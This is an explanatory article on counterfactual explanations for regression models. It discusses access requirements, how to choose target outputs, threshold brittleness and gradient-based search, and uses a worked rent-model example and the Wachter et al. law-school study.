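# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations for deployed regression models

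## What counterfactual explanations are, and what access they need

A counterfactual explanation of a model's output is a version of the model's input, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a specified different output. The philosopher David Lewis was writing about counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had something been different, by 1973. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) credits a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with bringing the idea to machine learning, and collects 39 papers on the subject.

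In the standard example, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know what would have had to be different for the model to accept it. One possible answer, given by Artelt and Hammer (2019) in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, is that the model would have accepted the same person with 500 dollars more income a month and no second credit card, with everything else unchanged.

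Counterfactual explanations are a type of contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this output rather than that one?" Someone who asks why a bank turned them down is usually comparing that outcome with being accepted, which narrows what the explanation needs to mention. Some contrastive explanations list the features that must be present or absent for the model to reach its decision, called pertinent positives and negatives. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a complete alternative input.

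People can easily mistake a counterfactual explanation for the main reason behind a decision. "With 10,000 dollars more income you would have got the loan" describes a change that would have reversed the decision. It may simply be the smallest such change, even if a low credit score weighed most in the refusal. Verma and colleagues list the failure of counterfactuals to identify the principal reason among the field's open problems. There is also usually more than one change that would have reversed the decision. Artelt and Hammer call this the Rashomon effect and note that it is unclear which of the competing counterfactuals an explainer should pick.

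The explanation also describes the model, and the world only indirectly. An applicant who gets the raise and reapplies will get the loan if the bank still uses the same model. Verma and colleagues point out that banks and credit card companies may replace their models every 12 to 18 months.

Most methods turn the definition into an optimisation problem. Write x for the case (the particular input whose prediction needs explaining, which papers often call the query instance), f for the model, y′ for the output the questioner has in mind, and d for some measure of distance between inputs. The task is then to

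minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′, subject to f(x′) = y′.

A proposed x′ is valid if the model gives the requested output for it, and plausible if it resembles inputs that occur in reality. The formula does not guarantee plausibility, so it also comes close to describing an adversarial example, a tiny change that someone makes to an input to fool a classifier. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes the two by their changes: adversarial examples typically change many features very slightly, whereas a useful counterfactual changes a few features by amounts that a person could act on.

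### When the output is a number

The loan model is a classifier, which outputs a label from a short list. A regression model outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as a price, an electrical load or a score. When there are only two labels, the only different output is the other label. But even a tiny change to a regression model's input usually changes its output, so someone has to specify which outputs would count as different. Those outputs are the target set.

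A made-up model of monthly rent is enough to see most of what follows:

rent = 200 + 12 × area − 50 × distance from the centre,

with area in square metres and distance in kilometres. For a flat of 50 m² at 4 km the model predicts 200 + 600 − 200 = 600. Suppose the owner asks why the prediction is 600 rather than 700. A flat of the same size at 2 km would get 700. So would a flat at 4 km with 58.3 m². Both are valid counterfactuals, and the owner could build others by moving a little on each feature.

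The gradient of a model is the list of rates at which its output changes as each input feature changes. For the rent model, it is 12 per square metre and −50 per kilometre. A counterfactual search can use the gradient to decide which way to change the features (here, a larger flat or one closer in) and roughly by how much. The rent model is linear, so its gradient is the same for every flat. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so a search has to recompute it at each step.

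Some models have no useful gradient. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree gives the same number across a range of inputs and then jumps to another. Between jumps, the forest's gradient is zero, so a gradient method doesn't work on it, even with access to the complete code. This is why Verma and colleagues list gradient methods as suitable only for differentiable models, which are smooth enough for the gradient to exist.

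### Levels of access

An explainer can use three things: the model's prediction interface, its internals, and its training data. The prediction interface returns a prediction for each input sent to it, and each such call is a query. The internals are the model's parameters, or code from which software can compute gradients. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) names three of the possible combinations, and the table adds a fourth.

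| Setting | Prediction interface | Gradients or parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes |
| Grey-box | yes | yes | no |
| (no name) | yes | no | yes |
| Doubly black-box | yes | no | no |

In one common but unnamed setting, a company gives its records to a vendor, which fits a model to them and returns an interface to the model.

Other authors define these access levels differently, and "grey-box" is the term most likely to mislead. Schleich and Zhang call a method grey-box if it needs the model's code, for instance to compute a gradient, regardless of whether it uses training data. They reserve "black-box" for methods that treat the model as an oracle, submitting inputs and seeing only the outcomes. They note that "black-box" has no agreed definition and that several earlier systems called black-box still needed the code. Verma and colleagues have separate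 levels for access to complete internals, to gradients and to the prediction function alone, but none for training data. A gradient method that also uses training data therefore needs white-box access in Idé and Abe's terms but is grey-box in Schleich and Zhang's.

The most important question for counterfactual search is whether the explainer can read the model's parameters or compute its gradients. Here, white-box access means that they can, with or without the training data. Query access means that they can only send inputs and read predictions, and doubly black-box access is query access without the training data. Idé and Abe also apply "doubly black-box" to users who have the source code but do not fully understand the algorithm. That seems too broad for counterfactual search, since software can often compute gradients from code that its user does not understand.

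Artelt and Hammer say that in theory a prediction interface is enough, because any model can go into the formula above. In practice they found the black-box search hard enough to devote their survey to white-box methods, which exploit the model's internals, and they recommend those methods wherever the internals are available. In the rent example, anyone who can read the model's formula gets the 58.3 m² by solving one equation, while anyone who can only query the model has to try areas until the prediction comes out at 700. This is easy for a linear model with two features. Schleich and Zhang have in mind models with hundreds of features, each with a large range of possible values, where trial and error is hopeless without a good way to choose the next input.

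### What the training data are for

The formula contains only f and d, but choosing d may still require training data. One of the owner's two counterfactuals changes the distance by 2 km and the other changes the area by 8.3 square metres. In raw units, the flat at 2 km is closer to the real one, but that compares kilometres with square metres. If the model took distance in metres, the other flat would be closer.

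The usual remedy is to measure each change against how much the feature typically varies. Suppose the typical spreads (standard deviations) in the rental market are 10 m² and 2 km. One spread of area adds 120 to the rent, and one spread of distance subtracts 100. Reaching 700 then takes an increase of 0.83 spreads in area or a decrease of one spread in distance, so the larger flat is now the nearer counterfactual. The model and the question are the same as before, but the answer changed because the comparison now uses information about how flats vary, which comes from data.

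Artelt and Hammer note that someone with only a prediction interface cannot compute one popular distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation in the training data (the median distance of its values from their own median). Their fallback is to set all the weights to 1, which measures each change in the feature's raw units. Schleich and Zhang divide by the range of values a feature can take, so they need to know at least that range.

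Judging whether a counterfactual is plausible also depends on data. A prediction interface will return a rent for a 400 m² flat in the very centre, or for a 3 m² flat, without indicating that no such flat exists.

### Who ends up with queries only

Idé and Abe use the example of a building's energy consumption. A regression model predicts consumption from measurements such as outside temperature and humidity, and a large gap between the prediction and the meter reading suggests that something is wrong. Different vendors often develop the parts of the monitoring system, such as the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), the sensing and data collection, and the data management, each with proprietary technology. The people who run the building may therefore own the whole system but have no first-hand knowledge of the prediction model or the data behind it. To investigate a gap, they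 can only run the model on more inputs.

The IBM researchers faced this situation in practice. They worked with the company's Internet of Things business to obtain data from an office building in India, where a commercial tool predicted total wattage from 12 inputs describing the weather and the time. The facility's managers wanted short-term predictions to control the air conditioning, and also wanted to review past months to plan improvements. The researchers first interviewed ten professionals, who said that when reviewing past data they most wanted a diagnosis of unusual events.

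Schleich and Zhang mention other reasons a model's internals may be unavailable. Intellectual property restrictions may keep the model closed, or a company may offer it only as an online service, as Google does with its image-recognition interface.

In the building case, the researchers had no training data, but they had a month of hourly records of the model's inputs and the corresponding meter readings. A user in a doubly black-box setting will often have similar records and can estimate the typical spreads from them, although a month of temperatures is a poor guide to the range over a year. Idé and Abe also assume that users can query the model cheaply at any input. If the vendor charges for each call, or the interface rejects unusual inputs, query access is much less useful than the table suggests.

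### The claim that counterfactual methods do not apply

Idé and Abe's paper expands an earlier one from the same laboratory, IBM Research. In the earlier paper, *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) proposed likelihood compensation, a method for explaining why an observed value differs from a regression model's prediction when the model can only be queried and its training data is unavailable. They compared it with three other ways of scoring the inputs. They left out contrastive and counterfactual methods, which they said "are not valid competitors here" because such methods require white-box access to the model and people use them predominantly for classification. Idé and Abe repeated both reasons in the expanded version.

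Someone in the building manager's position can skip the whole literature on counterfactual explanation if the claim is right, but may find a good deal to use there if the claim is wrong or holds only for particular methods.

Idé and colleagues wrote of methods "such as" the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues and a 2018 method by Dhurandhar and others, so it is unclear how many other methods they meant to include. Their point about access looks sound for the two they cited. Dhurandhar also co-wrote the 2021 paper and was well placed to know what the 2018 method needs, and Verma and colleagues list the Wachter method as needing gradients.

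The claim is much less accurate as a statement about counterfactual methods in general. Verma and colleagues sorted 29 methods by the access each requires. Nine need gradients. Eight need the complete internals, mostly because they pass the model to a mathematical solver or trace the branches of decision trees. Ten need only the prediction function, and two can use either gradients or predictions alone, so 12 of the 29 can run on queries. Verma and colleagues write that a majority of methods use gradients, but their table supports at most 11 of 29. Their review dates from October 2020, so these methods were in print before the IBM paper appeared. A later version with more authors, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024), was published in ACM Computing Surveys.

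Query-only methods appeared early. The earliest method in the 2020 review's chronological table, by Lash and colleagues, predates Wachter's and needs only predictions. People may overlook it partly because it went under a different name, inverse classification.

The count of 12 overstates the options for someone without training data, because the review's access column covers only the model. Of the ten methods that need only predictions, three take steps to keep their counterfactuals realistic, and all three use existing data to do so. One moves between training examples and never proposes a new input, another combines parts of existing examples, and the third penalises distance from the nearest ones. The other seven do not try to stay close to the data. This suggests that in 2020 someone with access to neither the model's internals nor its training data could readily find a counterfactual,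 but had few ready-made ways to make it plausible.

The objection about classification accurately describes what researchers had mostly done, and Verma and colleagues also say that most work in the area concerns classification. But it does not show that the methods fail on regression. Artelt and Hammer had already written out the search for linear regression and two less common kinds of regression in 2019, by requiring a prediction within a stated tolerance of the desired number. However, they assumed full access to the model's parameters, so their work answers the objection about classification but not the one about access.

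Idé and colleagues ruled out a set of existing methods, but they thought contrastive explanation could extend beyond classifiers. They described likelihood compensation as the first principled framework for contrastive explanation in regression, and Idé and Abe say that it analyses anomalies "with a counterfactual hypothesis".

The building manager faces the remaining case, a model that outputs a number and can be queried, but whose training data is unavailable. A method that needs only queries may still apply only to models that output labels. But some of the difference between methods for labels and methods for numbers is only notation. GeCo searches by queries, and Schleich and Zhang describe it for a model that outputs a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as the good outcome. Replacing 0.5 with 700 makes the same condition fit the owner's question about rent. GeCo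 also needs a database from which to draw realistic values, but Schleich and Zhang allow records of past cases instead of the training set, and the building manager has such records.

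## Deciding what counts as a different outcome when the output is a number

For a classifier, the nearest different outcome lies just past the boundary where the label flips, and the distance to that boundary is useful to know. The rent model has no such boundary. Adding 0.0008 m² to the 50 m² flat raises its predicted rent by about a cent, from 600 to 600.01, which is already a different output. For any change in area, a smaller one also changes the prediction, so there is no nearest input with a different output. A random forest does have a nearest different output because its predictions change in jumps, but the nearest jump may also be worth only a few cents. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (Spooner, Long and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that a counterfactual for a regression model can be correct but uninformative because it is almost identical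 to the original case.

### What the question contrasts

Ordinary why-questions raise a version of this problem. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that many have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is an alternative he calls the foil. A cause that explains P against one foil may not explain it against another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of food reserves explains why India, rather than some other country, has one.

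Lipton also argues that people contrast P with a specific foil, rather than with "not P", because "not P" is too vague. If Johnson had not won the race, we could not say what would have been different beforehand. "Not 600" is vague in the same way, since endlessly many slightly different flats would satisfy it.

When the output is a number, Q can be a range of values as well as a single value. Lipton gives a close example: a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Here, "fell" covers every lower reading.

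Q can also come from another case. The owner might ask why this flat gets 600 when the one next door gets 700. Lipton thinks that people who make such comparisons usually want to know about their own case, and that the neighbour stands in for how things might have been. On that reading, the neighbour's flat has simply supplied the number 700. (Lipton was writing about the causes of events. A counterfactual for the rent model concerns the model's arithmetic, and larger flats need not be the cause of higher rents.)

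*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) similarly recommends that users of machine learning models state a reference value as part of their question, for instance by asking why a model values an item at 1,200 dollars when it usually costs 1,000.

An auction example from Letzgus and colleagues shows how an explanation depends on the reference value. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. With a reference of zero, each bidder gets about half the credit for the price. If the seller's minimum is 1,000 and the question is why the price exceeded it, only the higher bidder gets credit. The example divides an output among its inputs rather than finding a counterfactual, but counterfactuals depend on the reference too. Lowering the price to 1,000 requires changing only the higher bid, while lowering it to 800 requires changing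 both.

### Choosing the target set

The different outcome can be **an exact value**, such as the 700 in the owner's question "why 600 rather than 700?" This suits any question that includes a figure, such as a budget or last year's consumption. However, there may be no input for which the model predicts exactly that figure. A random forest, for example, has only finitely many possible outputs.

*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out the common way round this, which comes from the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues. It replaces the strict requirement with a penalty for missing the target. With a squared penalty, the search minimises

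d(x, x′) + λ (f(x′) − y′)²,

where λ sets how heavily a miss counts. A fixed λ makes the target soft, and the rent model shows how soft. If distance is the sum of the changes in area and location, each measured in typical spreads, the cheapest way to raise the rent is to enlarge the flat. The search then stops 1/(240λ) short of 700. With λ = 0.001 it returns a flat with a predicted rent of about 696, and with λ = 0.0001 one at about 658. Most owners would not accept 658 as an answer to a question about 700. So someone has to raise λ until the miss is tolerable, or state a tolerance directly as Artelt and Hammer did, and either way there is a second number to choose.

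A **minimum change** target includes every output that differs from the original by at least a threshold ε. This is useful to an auditor who has no particular outcome in mind and wants to know what would move the prediction appreciably. But it ignores direction, so with ε = 50, a flat of 54.2 m² (rent 650) and one of 45.8 m² (rent 550) are equally good answers, though the owner probably cares about only one of them. Adding a direction is easy, but choosing ε is harder, and the model provides no basis for choosing it.

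Several recent methods let the user specify the desired outcome as an interval. *EvoMorph* (2026), a method for models that predict a number from a time series such as a pulse signal, takes a user-specified set of desired outcomes. *CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance from a prediction to the nearest point of the desired range, so every prediction inside the range scores zero. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) uses the same measure for insurance models, with a range from zero to an upper bound. An interval suits people who would accept any value on one side of a threshold, such as a policyholder who wants a lower premium.

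All values inside the interval count equally, so a search for the nearest input returns one whose prediction is at the edge. If the owner asks for a rent between 700 and 750, the nearest answer is still the 58.3 m² flat at exactly 700, and the upper limit has no effect. The same holds whenever the features and the output can vary continuously, because any path from the original input to one with a prediction deeper inside the interval crosses the edge first.

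Intervals are more useful when outputs come in steps. In Fernandes Machado and Huang's flood-insurance example, policyholders could change only whether the building is elevated, the type of basement, and where they keep the insured contents. For one policyholder, the model predicted damage of 0.46 of the insured value, and the target was a 10 per cent reduction, to about 0.41. Elevating the building brought the prediction to 0.38, and moving some of the contents upstairs brought it to 0.31. Both changes satisfy the interval, although neither gives 0.41. The researchers say they chose the 10 per cent for illustration, and their method takes the upper bound as given.

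A prediction inside the target interval also does not mean that the real outcome will be there. After the contents move upstairs, the upper end of the model's 80 per cent prediction interval is 0.56, worse than the 0.46 the policyholder started with. Fernandes Machado and Huang therefore propose a stricter test, in which this upper end must also meet the target. They calibrate it on records of actual outcomes kept out of training.

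The stricter test can considerably change which recommendations qualify. One driver in their second example had a predicted claim frequency of 22 per cent and a target of 20. Avoiding extreme acceleration lowered the prediction to 18 per cent, but the upper end was still 35. Giving up both rush-hour driving and extreme braking did pass, lowering the prediction to 10 per cent and the upper end to 20. On the flood data, the model was too uncertain for the researchers to impose the stricter test, so they accepted recommendations with relatively low upper ends.

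Someone can also turn the regression model into a classifier by choosing a cut-off and calling every output above it "high" and the rest "low". This makes sense where a decision already depends on that value, as when a lender approves everyone who scores above a fixed number. It also allows the use of the many methods that need class labels. In *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) extend their system for explaining decisions to regression in this way. They split the outcomes at a chosen value and estimate the probability that changing a feature would move the outcome across it. They tested this on a model that predicts credit scores between 0 and 1, with the split at 0.5.

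Researchers sometimes choose a cut-off for convenience. Dandl and colleagues designed their method to handle regression, but in their example with real data they split an expert jury's coffee scores at the median "for simplicity" and called the halves good and bad. In one of the resulting counterfactuals, a Taiwanese coffee would count as good if it were grown at about 965 metres instead of 800, but the grower does not learn how many points that would add. The cut-off also depends on which coffees are in the dataset. Half of them count as good whatever their overall quality, and adding a few hundred better ones would raise the cut-off.

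Letzgus and colleagues show that a cut-off discards how far the output is above or below it. For a price P and a cut-off of 1,000, the formulas P²/1000 and 1000 + tanh(P − 1000), where tanh levels off at 1, are both above 1,000 exactly when P is. But when P is 1,100, the first gives 1,210 and the second about 1,001. An explanation based only on the label cannot distinguish a healthy profit from a sale at one unit above the base price.

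Reporting the number as well as the label recovers some of this. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) analyses classifiers that assign labels by thresholding a score. It finds that if the explainer also reports the counterfactual's score, the counterfactual is informative about a broader class of models, those whose score can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. A regression model already returns the number with every query, so reporting it takes no extra work.

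Keeping the number also helps someone with query access, because a search that receives only "below 700" after each attempt cannot rank 690 as closer to the cut-off than 610. The search works better if it uses the predicted rents and applies the cut-off only when deciding whether to accept a result.

When a building manager asks why a meter reading differs from the model's prediction, the observed reading is the target value, so no one has to choose one. This works only for past cases, and the target includes any error in the meter.

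### Why thresholds are brittle

Spooner and colleagues object to minimum-change thresholds in particular. They describe a model whose output rises with its input and two values of the threshold ε, one slightly larger than the other. An input near the case may change the output enough to meet the smaller threshold but just miss the larger one, and the next input that meets the larger one may be much farther away. A small increase in ε can therefore replace a nearby counterfactual with a distant one, and nobody could know beforehand which threshold was better.

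In the linear rent model, raising ε from 45 to 50 moves the nearest larger flat only from 53.75 to 54.2 m², but the shift can be much larger in a model whose predictions have a plateau. Suppose a rent model built from decision trees predicts 600 for flats under 55 m², 648 from there up to 90 m², and 700 from 90 m² upwards. For the same 50 m² flat, a threshold of 45 gives a counterfactual of 55 m², while a threshold of 50 gives one of 90 m², because 648 is only 48 above the original prediction of 600. The owner is told that the flat would need five or forty more square metres, depending on a threshold that may have been chosen because it was a round number.

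The same thing can happen with an interval or a cut-off, since a prediction can narrowly miss either one. Someone who can only query the model is especially likely to have this problem, because they cannot see the plateaus in advance.

### Scoring outputs smoothly

As a remedy, Spooner and colleagues replace the threshold with what they call a potential, a smooth function that gives every output a score. The search then looks for the input whose output scores highest. Their recommended family combines an exponential and a polynomial. For an increase, the score is

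z² exp(−z²), where z = (new output − original output) / w,

and w is the size of change the user wants. Outputs below the original score zero. There is a mirror image for decreases, and adding the two gives a version that accepts either direction.

An unchanged output has z = 0 and scores zero, so the trivial one-cent counterfactual scores almost zero. At half the desired change (z = 0.5), the score is 0.25 × exp(−0.25), or 0.195. It peaks at exp(−1), or 0.368, at exactly the desired change (z = 1), and falls to 4 × exp(−4), or 0.073, at twice that change (z = 2). The score therefore penalizes overshooting, which a threshold does not. The table gives the scores of three possible rents for the flat that now gets 600.

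| Predicted rent | w = 50 | w = 100 | w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 0.368 | 0.195 | 0.059 |
| 700 | 0.073 | 0.368 | 0.195 |
| 800 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.368 |

Each column has a different winner, so the user still has to decide how much change to ask for. Setting w to 100 means asking for 700, as the owner did with an exact value. Spooner and colleagues also had to choose w in their own tests. They placed the peak at a probability of 50 per cent in one test and at fixed percentage increases in taxi journey times in the other.

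In the tree-based example, the potential moves the jump but does not remove it. The best-scoring rent is 648 at both w = 45 and w = 50, so the nearest suitable flat stays at 55 m². At w = 72, a rent of 648 still scores 0.285 against 0.280 for 700, but 700 scores higher at w = 73, and the answer jumps from 55 to 90 m². Some jump of this kind is unavoidable when the model can output only 600, 648 or 700. Someone who wants 48 more should get the smaller flat and someone who wants 100 more should get the larger one, so any rule that returns a single answer has to switch somewhere in between.

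A yes-or-no verdict on whether a counterfactual is valid still requires a threshold. Spooner and colleagues define the target set as all outputs that score at least a chosen fraction of the best achievable score. If that fraction is 90 per cent and w is 100, the rule accepts rents from about 678 to 724, an interval the user could have stated directly.

The potential also scores only the output, so it does not distinguish a flat of 55 m² from one of 89 m² when the tree-based model predicts 648 for both. Keeping the counterfactual close to the case requires a separate distance penalty or a limit on the changes, both of which Spooner and colleagues allow. Their claim to have resolved the robustness problem seems too strong, because the choice of w and of the penalty or limit is still arbitrary.

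The potential does rank near misses. With a strict threshold of 50, the rent of 648 fails. With w = 72, two quite different flats score almost equally well, and the explainer can present both. A potential also gives a usable result when the desired change cannot be achieved. For example, Spooner and colleagues asked what would double a taxi journey's predicted duration, and their search returned increases of nearly 58 per cent.

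With any kind of target, a practical way to deal with brittleness is to try several values and see whether the answer changes. For the tree-based model, thresholds of 40, 45, 50 and 55 would give flats of 55, 55, 90 and 90 m². These results show the owner the plateau, which is arguably more useful than either flat alone. Trying several values need not take many more queries, since the explainer can keep the earlier predictions and compare them with each new target.

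### Whether a numeric contrast is natural

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) still consider counterfactuals a better fit for classification than for regression. Their survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, covers explanation methods for the fast models that engineers fit to slow simulations, which mostly output numbers. They call counterfactuals "less straightforward" for regression because there is no natural class boundary to cross. They say a numeric target is possible but often less intuitive. For engineering diagnosis, they prefer methods that give each input a contribution score.

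They make an exception for problems such as reliability analysis and systems with bifurcations (points where behaviour changes abruptly). In those problems, the boundary comes from the engineering. For example, a beam fails above a certain load, so an engineer can ask what would have kept the predicted load below that limit.

A natural foil can also come from what the person expected. People often ask why-questions because an outcome surprised them, which means they already had another one in mind. The owner who expected 700 has an intuitive target, even though nothing special happens in the model at 700. The doubt raised in the survey applies better to someone who asks only "why 600?". The explainer should ask that person what rent they expected before starting a search.

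## Searching when gradients are available

Once the owner has settled on a target rent, the next step is to find a flat for which the model predicts that rent. If the explainer can compute the model's gradients, the usual starting point is the method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) write in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* that this method lays the foundation for most state-of-the-art approaches. Eight of the ten search methods in their software package need gradients, but they say they focused mainly on gradient methods when developing it.

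### The objective and the search

The soft penalty from the previous section is one part of this method. In full, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The maximum over λ restores the strict requirement that f(x′) = y′. If a candidate misses the target even slightly, a large enough λ makes the miss arbitrarily expensive, so only exact hits have a finite score. No program can use an infinite λ, so in practice the search approaches it in stages:

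1. Pick a small λ and a random starting input.
2. Change the input step by step to reduce the objective.
3. If the prediction is still too far from y′, raise λ and minimise again.
4. Repeat from other random inputs and keep the best result.

The search uses restarts because a neural network's predictions can rise and fall many times between two inputs. A search that only moves downhill may stop at a local minimum that is far from the best answer, or at one where the prediction hasn't reached the target.

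The gradient is used only in step 2. In this example, the target is 660 for the flat with a predicted rent of 600, and changes are measured in typical spreads (10 m² and 2 km, as before). One extra spread of area adds 120 to the rent, and one extra spread of distance subtracts 100. The distance term d is the sum of the squared changes. With λ = 0.001, the objective at the original flat falls at a rate of 14.4 per spread of extra area and 12 per spread of reduced distance. If each step is 0.01 times the current rates, the first enlarges the flat by 1.44 m² and moves it 0.24 km closer in, which raises the rent to 629. The second step raises it to 644, and by the tenth it is within five cents of 657.6, where the search converges.

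With λ = 0.01 and the same step size, the first step overshoots to 893, and each later one lands farther from the target, on alternating sides. This is one reason to use an optimiser that sets its own step sizes. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard tool for training neural networks, which adjusts the step for each feature according to its recent gradients. Software that trains a model by adjusting its weights can also run the counterfactual search, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input instead.

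Like the general formula in the first section, this objective does not require a gradient. Wachter and colleagues call the choice of optimiser "relatively unimportant" and say that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well. For neural networks, that means a gradient method in practice. But someone who can only query the model could minimise the same objective with a search that compares predictions, or with gradients estimated from queries.

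### Whose black box stays closed

The title of the 2017 paper, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box", means that the model stays closed to the person who receives the explanation. The search itself uses ADAM, which relies on gradients, so it usually needs more than the query access the title suggests. Wachter and colleagues were writing about European data-protection law and wanted companies to be able to explain a decision without conveying the model's internal logic, which may be a trade secret and which few recipients could follow. A rejected applicant can learn that an income of £45,000 would have been enough without knowing anything about the model's weights.

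The company computing the explanation does use gradients. Wachter and colleagues say that efficient computation is possible "by virtue of state-of-the-art algorithms being differentiable". Idé and colleagues described the method as needing white-box access, which is true of how its inventors ran it, but the definition doesn't require that access.

### The law-school example

Their other objection was that people use such methods predominantly for classification. That may be true of later use, but the first worked example in the 2017 paper is a regression. A small neural network predicts law students' average first-year grade from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score. The grades are normalised so that 0 is the average, and the counterfactuals show what would have to change for the model to predict exactly 0. The paper also defines counterfactual explanations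 in general in terms of scores, as giving the values for which the model would have returned "score p′" instead of p.

Wachter and colleagues ran the search with several distances. The table shows the results for five students under two of these distances. "Unscaled" is the sum of squared changes in raw units. "Scaled" is the sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation. Both searches restrict race to its two recorded values, and both return "white" for every student, including the two recorded as black.

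| Predicted grade | Race | GPA | Exam | Unscaled: GPA | Unscaled: exam | Scaled: GPA | Scaled: exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | white | 3.1 | 39.0 | 1.5 | 38.4 | 3.1 | 34.0 |
| 0.54 | white | 3.7 | 48.0 | −1.6 | 45.9 | 3.7 | 32.4 |
| −0.77 | black | 3.3 | 28.0 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 3.3 | 33.5 |
| −0.83 | black | 2.4 | 28.5 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 2.4 | 35.8 |
| −0.57 | white | 2.7 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 2.7 | 34.9 |

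In raw units, the search penalizes a one-point change in GPA as much as a one-point change in exam score. But exam scores differ between students by tens of points and GPAs by only one or two, so the unscaled search mostly changes GPA. For the first student, it finds that a GPA of 1.5 instead of 3.1 would have given an average prediction. For the second, it returns a negative GPA. With scaling, the first student's GPA stays at 3.1 and the exam score falls from 39 to 34.

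The scaled columns also replace squares with absolute values, so an intermediate run used scaling with squares to separate the two effects. It gave the first student a GPA of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0, so scaling accounts for nearly all of the difference. The absolute values removed the small remaining change in GPA.

Scaling did not stop the search from returning impossible values for race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black. When Wachter and colleagues let the optimiser treat race as a continuous variable, the unscaled search returned values such as 0.3, −0.4 and −1.0, and the scaled search still returned 0.1 and 0.2. A gradient method moves smoothly through values that no student can have, so they fixed the problem by ruling those values out.

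The explanations for the two black students change their race as well as their exam score, and Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the prediction depends on race. They warn against concluding that race has no influence when an explanation leaves it unchanged. A counterfactual lists one sufficient set of changes, and the other features may still influence the model. The last student's explanation changes only the exam score, yet a comparison of rows suggests that race mattered there too. The black student in the third row has a higher GPA and a much higher exam score than this white student but a lower predicted grade.

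The first two students have above-average predictions. Because the target is exactly the average, their explanations describe how to do worse. If the target were at least the average, both students would already meet it.

The paper's second example is closer to classification. A similar network estimates the risk of diabetes, between 0 and 1, for women of Pima heritage from eight measurements, and the explanations describe what would give a risk score of 0.5. Wachter and colleagues limited each measurement to its range in the training data, which would also have prevented the GPA of 8.4. One explanation says that a woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3 and her other measurements had stayed the same. All three explanations end at 0.51 because the search stops once the score is close enough to 0.5. This is fine for an exact target with a small tolerance,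 but someone who asked how to get a risk of 0.5 or lower would have received an invalid counterfactual.

### What the distance does to the answer

The rent model makes it possible to check such a search by hand, since for a linear model with squared distance the answer has a formula, which Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derive in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. Applied to the flat, it says that the search covers the fraction

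24,400 λ / (1 + 24,400 λ)

of the 60 that the owner asked for, where 24,400 is 120² + 100². With absolute distance, the search stops 1/(240λ) short, as in the previous section. The predicted rents, for a target of 660, are:

| λ | Squared distance | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 643 | 618 |
| 0.001 | 658 | 656 |
| 0.01 | 660 | 660 |

With absolute distance and λ below about 0.00007, the search returns the original flat, because the first square metre adds more to the distance than it removes from the penalty. These thresholds depend on the units of the output. If the model gave rents in cents, the squared miss would be 10,000 times larger, and λ would have to be 10,000 times smaller to produce the same flat. A value of λ that worked for one regression model therefore can't be relied on for another, and it is safer to fix a tolerance and raise λ until the search meets it.

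(Many later papers put the weight on the distance instead of the miss, so that a larger λ means a looser fit. Pawelczyk and colleagues do this but still describe increasing λ until the prediction meets the target, which would have the opposite effect.)

As λ grows, the two distance measures lead to different flats. The smallest squared change that gives a rent of 660 is 2.95 m² more area and 0.49 km less distance, while the smallest absolute change is 5 m² more area alone. Adding one spread of area raises the rent by 120, and removing one spread of distance raises it by only 100. Both count equally towards the absolute change, so the smallest total comes from changing only the area. With squares, each further change in a feature adds more to the total than the last, so splitting the change between the features gives a smaller total.

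The squared-distance answer moves each feature in proportion to its gradient. DeepFool, a 2016 method for finding adversarial examples, takes the same kind of step. With hundreds of features, squared distance would change nearly all of them a little. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend absolute distance, which favors changing few features, as a first choice that users should adapt to the task. In the rent model, though, the absolute-distance answer tells the owner nothing about location, which affects the prediction almost as much as area does.

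The recommended scaling also fails when more than half of the records share the same value of a feature, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides by zero. This is common for yes-or-no features, such as whether a flat has a lift. One solution is to count any change in such a feature as a distance of 1. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) does this for all categorical features. It does not base distance on how common each category is, because the number of people with a degree is a poor guide to how hard it is to get one.

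### Asking for several counterfactuals at once

An owner who hears about both the 5 m² change and an equivalent 1.2 km change understands the model better than one who hears about only one of them. Wachter and colleagues suggested that random restarts could supply several different counterfactuals. But the restarts may all produce the same one, and in the linear rent model they always will.

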